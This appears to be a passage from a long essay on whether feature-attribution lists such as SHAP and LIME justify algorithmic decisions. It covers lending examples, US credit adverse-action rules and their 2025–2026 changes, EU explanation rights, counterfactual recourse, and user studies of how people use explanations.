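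Proxies cause a similar difficulty even when the inputs are readable. *What we owe to decision‑subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) discusses a tool that Amazon developed to rate job candidates and abandoned because it had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's soccer". A list of influential words would have included "women's", but it wouldn't have shown whether the tool was responding to the word or to the candidate's gender.

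Grant and colleagues argue that if a feature is an improper basis for a decision, a close stand-in for it often is too. They also point out that a network can infer gender from many inputs together and represent it across many of its units, even if no input records it. The weight might then be spread over dozens of words, none weighted heavily enough to reach the top of the list. No simple rule determines which stand-ins are improper. For example, a doctorate in philosophy is statistically associated with gender, but employers may still take it into account.

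"Decided on" also suggests that the model had a motive. Grant and colleagues accept that these systems don't have beliefs in the relevant sense, but think people can still ask which rules a system implements. An inference rule answers a factual question about a person, such as how likely they are to reoffend, and a decision rule determines how to treat them given the answer. A system implements a rule if the rule accurately explains how the system is disposed to behave.

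Grant and colleagues give the example of an employer who awards raises using a program that a former employee wrote. The employer doesn't know that the program adds points for men. The raises depend on gender even though it plays no part in the employer's motives, and Grant and colleagues consider the method wrong for the same reasons as deliberate discrimination.

If "what the model decided on" means the rule it implements, one weight is rarely enough to identify it, since many rules can produce the same weight for the same case. A list of top features for one person can still expose a rule that a general summary would miss. Grant and colleagues imagine a tool that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. The name is so rare that the rule would barely affect the tool's overall behaviour, but if the list for a defendant named Aloysius included names, his name could come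 first.

### What the weight leaves out

A heavily weighted feature may be a bad reason for a decision even if the list is faithful and the reader has described the feature correctly. A moving company can justify giving lifting ability a large weight in its hiring model because its staff carry furniture. If a publisher's hiring model gave lifting ability the same weight, the list would look the same, but the publisher couldn't justify the weight that way.

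Vredenburgh discusses employers who use credit scores to judge whether job applicants are trustworthy. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that credit scores are a doubtful sign of trustworthiness. She would need to know both to make a good case against the decision.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note that a US credit notice may also give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the residence was too short or why that matters. They still describe such reasons as closer to a justification than to advice on getting a different result. But a factor's name is at most the beginning of a justification, because it leaves out why the factor should count.

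A feature that is usually a good reason for a decision can be a bad one for a particular person. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a judge is deciding whether to grant bail to a man with a long criminal record. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, rates him as high risk. His neurologist then testifies that a brain tumour caused his past crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A list of top features with "criminal record" first could describe entirely accurately how COMPAS rated him, but his record would still be a poor reason to keep him in jail.

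Sometimes the mistake is in what the system does with a feature. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. For example, a seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. An attribution list for her debt notice might correctly put yearly income first, but it would miss the mistake in the averaging, which isn't a feature and so can't get a weight. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

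The list also omits choices that people made about the system, including the threshold that turned the score into a refusal and the outcome the model predicts. A lender could choose to predict whether a customer will default, how much profit the customer will bring in, or whether the loan will cause hardship. An applicant could accept every weight on the list and still have a good objection to the threshold or the choice of outcome.

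### Two lenders with the same list

Suppose two lenders estimate the risk of default with the same formula,

risk = 0.02 + 0.03 × overdrafts + 0.10 × debt-to-income ratio,

where "overdrafts" is the number of times the applicant's account was overdrawn in the past year. Both refuse anyone with a risk above 0.20. At both, the average applicant has 2 overdrafts, a ratio of 0.3 and therefore a risk of 0.11. An applicant with 6 overdrafts and a ratio of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25, so either lender would refuse the loan. Measured against the average, overdrafts get a weight of +0.12 and the debt ratio gets +0.02.

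At Lender A, overdrafts predict default because each one costs the customer fees, leaving less money for loan repayments. Lender B's formula comes from old records in which one branch counted every overdrawn day as a separate overdraft. That branch served a town whose main employer had closed, and many of the branch's customers defaulted. The high counts and the defaults coincided only by accident, and overdrafts don't predict default among Lender B's new applicants.

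SHAP calculates its weights from the model, the case and the reference values. These are the same at both lenders, so the lists have to be the same, and neither contains an error. The overdrafts explain both refusals but can justify only Lender A's. A more faithful method or a more readable model wouldn't distinguish the lenders, because the whole formula is already visible.

The difference is in how Lender B's branch kept its records and how new applicants repay. Testing the formula on other records from the same period wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would contain the same accident. Lender B would also be slow to discover it from experience, because it refuses the people with the most overdrafts and so never learns whether they would have repaid.

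The list for the "Posting" classifier exposed a similar accident because the word is an absurd sign of atheism. Grant and colleagues mention a CV-screening tool that learned to favour applicants named Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data had once had a star employee of that name. Anyone who saw "Jared" on a list would be suspicious. But overdrafts are a plausible sign of financial trouble, so a loan officer would probably accept Lender B's list as readily as Lender A's.

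A lender could reasonably rely on a pattern that holds among new applicants without knowing the causal mechanism behind it, just as a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm although it doesn't cause one. The mechanism matters more to an applicant who wants to become a better risk. At Lender A, avoiding overdrafts would save her fees and make repayment easier, while at Lender B it would only improve her score.

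Accurate prediction isn't always enough to justify a decision either. Grant and colleagues call evidence "morally inadmissible" when a decision-maker has a duty to set it aside. Their example is an employer who avoids hiring members of a racial group because structural discrimination has left them less qualified on average. They argue that this would be unfair even if the employer were right about the averages. Race explained the prediction about Mr. Z, but by this standard it couldn't justify treating him as a suspect, however reliable the pattern was.

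### Can a false model explain?

Rudin rejects all after-the-fact explanations of black-box models. She holds that they "must be wrong", as Sullivan reports in *SIDEs* (2024). Fleisher calls a closely related criticism the rationalization objection. A surrogate such as LIME's calculates something different from the model and doesn't always reproduce its outputs, so critics argue that it only supplies a plausible story. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call what a reader gains from such stories "ersatz understanding".

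Fleisher accepts that surrogates work differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it. A simple surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. He argues that a surrogate can still help a reader understand the model, because scientists often learn from false models.

The ideal gas law represents molecules as if they didn't interact, yet it predicts pressure well in many conditions. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the fact that bats do better in the long run if they return favours. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

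Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates idealize in the same ways. They are simple enough for people to follow, they assign zero to features that make no important difference, and they focus on small changes near the case. Sullivan also points out that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and she tries to distinguish idealization from deception.

The comparison with the ideal gas law is a good answer to the charge that a false model can't explain anything, but it doesn't show that a particular LIME list is right. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, whereas a LIME user often doesn't know how far from the case the surrogate remains accurate. Physicists also choose what the gas law treats as zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found a setting at which LIME gave a coefficient of zero to one of the only two features a model used, so a reader would be wrong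 to conclude from that zero that the feature was unimportant.

Fleisher concedes that attribution methods often disagree, that some are vulnerable to manipulation, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He claims only that the rationalization objection gives no reason in principle to abandon these methods.

His defence concerns whether an explanation is true to the model, but a justification needs more than that. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because a low income indicated a risk of default, Fleisher requires that income drove the decision and that the applicant can understand the explanation. A faithful and readable list of features could meet both conditions. But the bank is also claiming that low income indicates a risk of default, and the same claim about overdrafts would be false if Lender B made it.

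Krishnan, another philosopher, questions the demand for interpretability. Grant and colleagues quote her concern that people attach great importance to interpretability "in the absence of an adequate grasp of what the concept means". The ambiguity of "reason" supports her concern, since someone who asks for the reasons behind a refusal could be asking any of the questions about the refused loan.

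Fleisher replies by defining a model as interpretable to a person who can understand it well enough. Grant and colleagues use "rule transparency", the extent to which someone is in a position to know which rules a system implements. Both definitions are clear enough to use, but Lender B's formula satisfies them, so they don't capture what is wrong with its refusals.

### What decision-makers owe

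Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid. She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and contest mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these because he never learns the charge or the rules.

She doesn't think people generally need to know the detailed causes of the decision in their own case. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally brings about the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. She also wants institutions to provide free experts, much as welfare systems provide caseworkers.

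Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why a bare fact is not enough. Behm applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same information would not have done so. A list of top features would leave many applicants in the same position, with a clue that only an expert could use.

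She argues partly that explanations are practical to provide, citing tools that can show the weight of each criterion in an algorithm's decision. This is too optimistic if the weights are meant to reveal the rules, because models with different rules can have the same weights. For some high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

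*No right to an explanation*, however, argues that people have no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Even if that is correct, a lender could still wrong an applicant by refusing her for a bad reason. Grant and colleagues start from this kind of wrong. They imagine a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin and says so. The defendant has a full explanation, but the judge has still failed to give the case due consideration.

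Grant and colleagues hold that due consideration requires decision-makers to use procedures that respond properly to people's moral claims, including claims not to be judged on inadmissible evidence and not to have readily available evidence in their favour ignored. Someone who relies on a black box often can't tell whether its rules are consistent with these claims. With an interpretable model, the decision-maker already knows the rule and can ask directly whether it is acceptable. Grant and colleagues allow that explanation tools may sometimes reveal enough of a black box's rules to remove their objection.

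Grant and colleagues don't think the opacity of human judgement excuses black boxes, because a simple, readable model is often available and may predict about as well. They agree that people often misreport why they decided as they did, and that this counts to some extent against relying on human judgement.

By their standard, Lender B owes its applicants a serious attempt to find out whether overdrafts predict default among them, even if it never shows anyone a list. Lender A has to do the same work, because it can't rule out being in Lender B's position until it checks.

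## Reasons that lenders and other deciders must give by law

US law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant which factors led to the refusal, but not to show that they were good reasons for it. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it, for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must either list the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days (Cohen, *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*).

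The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the text that BankersOnline reproduces. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that they missed a qualifying score.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Barocas and colleagues report that lenders keep to four in practice. The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. Lender B from the previous section could therefore comply by writing "overdrafts", although overdrafts don't predict default among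 its new applicants.

The reason a lender gives must accurately describe the factor it used. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) considers a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with sufficient income, because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. Both "insufficient income" and "immigration status" would be inaccurate, so the journal suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, but under the instructions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender can't simply tick the closest reason if it wasn't the factor it used.

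### From a list of weights to a notice

The official interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. As in the example with income and debt, the choice of average can change which reason comes first.

Both methods suit a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. A factor's SHAP weight then equals the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average points, if the analyst draws replacement values independently from the same group. A lender that uses SHAP this way on a scorecard is therefore following the official method.

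Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 560 points when the average applicant gets 640. The weights divide the difference of −80 as follows.

| Column in the lender's data | Weight in points |
|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | −22 |
| Time with current employer | −18 |
| Missed payments | −16 |
| Length of residence | −14 |
| Age of newest account | −11 |
| Accounts opened in the past year | −9 |
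| Income | +10 |

In the notice, the lender lists the four features with the most negative weights and leaves out income, which counted in the applicant's favour. The applicant reads "use of card limit, length of employment, missed payments, length of residence", without the numbers.

The age of the newest account and the number of accounts opened both describe recent borrowing. If the lender treats them as one factor, the combined factor has a weight of −20 and becomes the second reason, and length of residence no longer appears on the notice. Under the official interpretation, the lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it's unclear from the interpretation whether these two columns count as one factor or two.

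The fit gets worse when features interact, because a factor then has no points of its own to compare with an average. The official interpretation accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of its own two methods, but a model with strong interactions may have no official result to compare with. A lender can still calculate SHAP weights, but it then relies on the Shapley formula's way of dividing joint effects, which nobody had in mind when federal regulators first published the interpretation in 1985.

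The replacement method also has legal consequences. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored. Conditional replacement can give weight to a column the model never uses, so a notice based on those weights could name a factor that played no part in the score. Independent replacement avoids this if the lender calculates the weights accurately.

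A list that is faithful to the scoring model can also give the wrong reasons if another part of the process led to the refusal. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason, whatever weights its scoring model produces. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the lender must give the reasons from the officer's review.

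The lender also can't rely only on the reasons supplied with a credit score. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a score it used, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision.

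### The US rules in late 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders they couldn't use a complex algorithm if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned against relying on the sample forms when the reasons listed on them didn't match the real ones.

Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said that it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice counts 67 withdrawn guidance documents and points out that the bureau didn't question their content.

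The duty to give reasons remains after the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted it. Section 1002.9 has no exception for complex models, and the instructions for the sample forms still include the warning about ticking the closest reason. But lenders now have less official guidance on applying the duty to machine learning, and less reason to expect the bureau to check whether they comply.

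A larger change to Regulation B, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise not get credit. The rule doesn't amend section 1002.9, and the bureau states that the rule adds or revises no disclosure requirements. The bureau also revised a comment to remind lenders that people turned away from a special-purpose programme must still get a notice.

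The rule does affect what an applicant can do with a notice. Suppose a lender gives "length of residence" as a reason, which excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Before July, Regulation B allowed a claim based on that effect. It now allows a claim about a neutral factor only if the lender designed or applied the factor as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. Other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for home loans, may still allow a claim based on effects.

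Courts may still overturn these changes. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that fair-lending groups and two analytics firms sued in Washington, D.C., in May but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In November the bureau asked the judge to uphold the rule, as Perera reports in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026). Two other organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer announced on behalf of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

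Colorado is due to go further than the federal rules on 1 January 2027. Companies that use automated systems in important decisions will have to provide additional information within 30 days of an adverse outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A federal credit notice can count if it also meets the state's requirements. Crosman (2026) adds in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them and let them correct mistakes. A federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement of the law while a legal challenge continues.

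### What European law asks for

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the leading case, which began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month. The operator based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment.

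The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to tell which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but the company doesn't have to describe every step of the calculation. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

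This requires more than Regulation B does. A notice that lists "length of residence" shows the applicant which data counted but not how, and US law expressly allows that. A European company that sent only such a list would probably not comply. Adding the weights would help, but models that treat the same data differently can produce identical weights, so even exact weights may not describe the procedure.

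Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on a system's high-risk status, it will probably have little practical force before then.

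### Four assumptions behind the advice

In the 1970s, Congress expected rejected applicants to learn from the reasons in the US notice "where and how their credit status is deficient". Barocas and colleagues argue that people can use principal reasons and counterfactual explanations in this way only if four assumptions hold, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.

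Their example has two features, income and length of employment. To put numbers on it, suppose a lender adds the applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times their years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 65. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has spent two years in the job scores 60. The lender could correctly tell this applicant that $5,000 more income, or six more months in the job, would have been enough.

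| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies now | $40,000 | 2 | 60 | no |
| Earns $5,000 more, with nothing else changed | $45,000 | 2 | 65 | yes |
| Takes a new job at $48,000 | $48,000 | 0 | 48 | no |
| Gets a $2,000 raise after four months | $42,000 | 2⅓ | 65.3 | yes |

The applicant who changes jobs increases their income by more than the lender recommended but ends up further from approval than before. They would need to earn $65,000 to qualify on the first day of the new job. The applicant who stays needs a smaller raise than the lender advised, because their time in the job also increases. The advice describes the second row of the table, where only income changes, but taking a new job or getting a raise later also changes the length of employment.

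Lenders also assume that they can compare changes in different features by looking at how those features vary in the data. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a lender has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year of employment. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. A lender that treats $5,000 as equal to a year would recommend waiting, while a lender that treats $10,000 as equal to a year would recommend earning more. Neither rate reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant, who may need the money too soon to wait a year or be unable to work more hours because they care for a relative.

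For similar reasons, advice about credit cannot ignore the rest of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance. A refusal that mentions length of employment gives this person a reason to stay, but staying may be a bad decision overall. If the notice lists only income and debt, the applicant may change jobs without knowing that this will count against them.

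Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and makes only yes-or-no decisions. Lenders often retrain their models, so an applicant may meet the old target and still be refused. Wachter and colleagues propose treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model has changed.

A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" would then not know whether the period was too short or too long. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheaper one.

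These objections apply to some models more than others. A lender can require its model to respond to each feature in only one direction and can commit to honouring its advice for a year, but it has much less control over which jobs are open to the applicant.

### Principal reasons or a route to approval

Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations can name different features for the same refusal. Suppose the lender in the example also deducts 30 points for a recent bankruptcy. A second applicant earns $60,000, has been in the job for three years and has a recent bankruptcy. The table compares this applicant's points with the average points of applicants who just pass.

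| | Income | Employment | Bankruptcy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 60 | 30 | −30 | 60 |
| Average of those who just pass | 42 | 25 | −2 | 65 |
| Difference | +18 | +5 | −28 | −5 |

The principal reason is bankruptcy, the only factor on which the applicant falls below the average. The counterfactual, which is also true, could be "you would have been approved with $5,000 more income", even though the applicant already earns $18,000 more than the average person who just passes.

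The counterfactual is better for recourse. The applicant can't undo a bankruptcy, and can't tell from a notice listing "bankruptcy" that a modest raise would have been enough. The counterfactual gives a feature, a direction and an amount, while a principal reason may give only the feature.

But if the bankruptcy belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant needs to know that it was on file. Advice about income would hide the error, and the applicant might spend a year trying to offset someone else's bankruptcy by earning more. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about discrimination: a counterfactual chosen because it is the easiest change could conceal that the decision depended largely on race. Principal reasons show people what a lender held against them even if they can't change it, which is a strong argument for keeping such reasons in a law against discrimination.

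A lender could provide both, along with several counterfactuals or a tool that lets applicants try out changes. This would let people use what they know about their own lives, but enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model, a risk companies are unlikely to accept. The lender could instead collect more information about each applicant's circumstances and tailor its advice. Barocas and colleagues object that people would then have to give up privacy to get an explanation meant to protect their autonomy.

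Any partial explanation also lets the lender choose what to leave out. The lender could recommend changes that lead to the interest rate most profitable for itself. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. At a minimum, they want the law to make lenders disclose how they choose the reasons. Regulation B lets lenders pick the method and doesn't require them to identify it in the notice.

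They also propose studying what rejected applicants did before a lender eventually approved them. Such records would reflect that income and length of employment change together, because they would describe people who had actually changed jobs or waited for a raise.

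## Whether the lists help people judge a model

Laws that require lenders to give reasons assume that people can use those reasons well. Researchers test such assumptions by giving people a task and checking whether they do it better with an explanation. In some experiments, people choose the better of two models or try to find a fault in one. In others, they decide when to follow a prediction, and in many they report only whether they feel they understand the model. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

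The experiments also test different kinds of explanation. Many, especially in medicine, use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that counted most towards the output. A heat map is a feature attribution with pixels as the features, but it shows no names or numbers, so results about heat maps may not apply to a list of words or loan criteria with their weights.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

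Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's word lists on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was the classifier that relied on "Posting" and the names of frequent posters. The other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many such words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
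|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse model had the higher test accuracy. The workers knew something about religion but weren't machine-learning experts. They read up to six messages, each shown with up to six weighted words from each classifier, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every version, including those with lists made by the rival method of removing one word at a time. They did better with LIME's lists.

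Workers also did much better when a procedure called submodular pick chose the messages than when the messages were chosen at random. Submodular pick scores each word by the square root of its total weight across all messages. It then repeatedly adds the message whose list has the highest total score for words not in the earlier lists, so that workers don't see the same few words six times.

This is good evidence that people can use weighted lists to choose between models. But every worker saw an explanation of some kind, so the experiment can't show how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

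In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each read ten messages, with ten listed words per message, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the result to new workers. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then revised each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round done the same way produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know the pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these words.

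The workers needed no expertise for this task because "Host" plainly has nothing to do with God. Few features in a credit model are so obviously out of place, and they would probably have kept Lender B's "overdrafts".

### Snow behind the wolves

In LIME's best-known experiment, which used photographs of wolves and huskies, people saw patches of images instead of weighted words. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by whether the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

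The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's patches and answered the questions again.

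| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, particularly after being asked how the classifier worked. The fault was also easy to see, since almost half of the students had named snow before seeing any explanation and both of the classifier's mistakes suggested it.

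### Faults that nobody has mentioned

A developer checking a real model doesn't know whether it has a fault or what the fault would look like. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal unrelated to breed. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about such signals.

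The feature attributions in this study were heat maps. Of the two other kinds of explanation, one showed how much the model relied on concepts a user had named in advance, and the other showed which training images had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
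|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. This slightly understates the effect of the heat maps, which lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure may still approve the model. Only people who had a warning and saw the named concepts rejected the faulty model.

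The researchers also examined the heat maps by computer. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image from the youngest group. The heat maps highlighted the tag in X-rays that had it, but gave little sign of a problem with the model in X-rays that didn't. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't rely on it, so a developer could reject a sound model. Maps for a model that relied on a blurred background were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

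A list has the same limitation, because it can only show features from the cases a person inspects. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, so six random messages have a 77% chance of including it. If a fault depends on a tag that appears on one X-ray in a hundred, six random X-rays have only a 6% chance of including the tag. Submodular pick searches the whole collection, but it gives a rare feature low importance unless the feature's weight is very large.

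The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also covers the search for such faults, and rules out any general guarantee that SHAP does better than guessing. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

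### Data scientists with SHAP charts

Professionals can miss faults in tabular data too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted several common problems in census data and gave 11 data scientists a model trained on it. Five used SHAP's weighted lists and charts. The other six used similar charts from a generalized additive model, which is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

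For example, the researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants spotted the problem, even though they were asked directly how age related to income. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, which spreads its weight over two columns, and one noticed that three job categories meant the same thing. Participants did better on broader questions, and ten saw the difficulty of applying a model trained on 1994 data to the present.

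In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Respondents leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced respondents did this less. Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much, partly because the tools are publicly available and produce charts.

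The 11 observed data scientists all had a tool, so that part of the study can't show whether they would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later made that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with charts from SHAP or a generalized additive model spent about a fifth as much time as those who used an ordinary workflow without explanations, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive versions of the tools didn't solve the problem, and people found them harder to use.

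Kaur and colleagues favour the explanation that people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. If asked how to reverse the prediction that a 37-year-old passenger survived, someone might suggest raising the age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But the model would still predict survival, because the passenger travelled first class. SHAP weights can't reliably show how to reverse a prediction, even when they are calculated exactly. The result therefore partly reflects people expecting too much of the charts, but that is a risk wherever the charts are shown.

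### Deciding when to follow a prediction

A doctor or fraud analyst usually can't replace the model and has to decide in each case whether to follow its prediction. When people follow a wrong prediction, researchers call it over-reliance. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 64 of the 80 correct predictions and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 74 cases right. With explanations, she accepts 72 correct predictions but overrules only 6 wrong ones, so she gets 78 right. Her accuracy improves even though she catches fewer of the model's mistakes, and she would have gotten 80 right by always following the model.

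An experiment limited to the 80 correct predictions would show her accuracy rising from 80% to 90% and miss the over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a favourable result from this kind of experiment. Its participants saw only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

Two studies of fraud detection come closest to the everyday use of top-feature lists. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts review payments that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally both of these with a list of the top six features. The list showed features that suggested fraud in red and the others in green. The lists came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter,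 a program that calculates weights for tree models.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They cut the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, as in the retailer's real reviews, and let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, and added lists of random or plainly irrelevant features as placebos.

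| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP list | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
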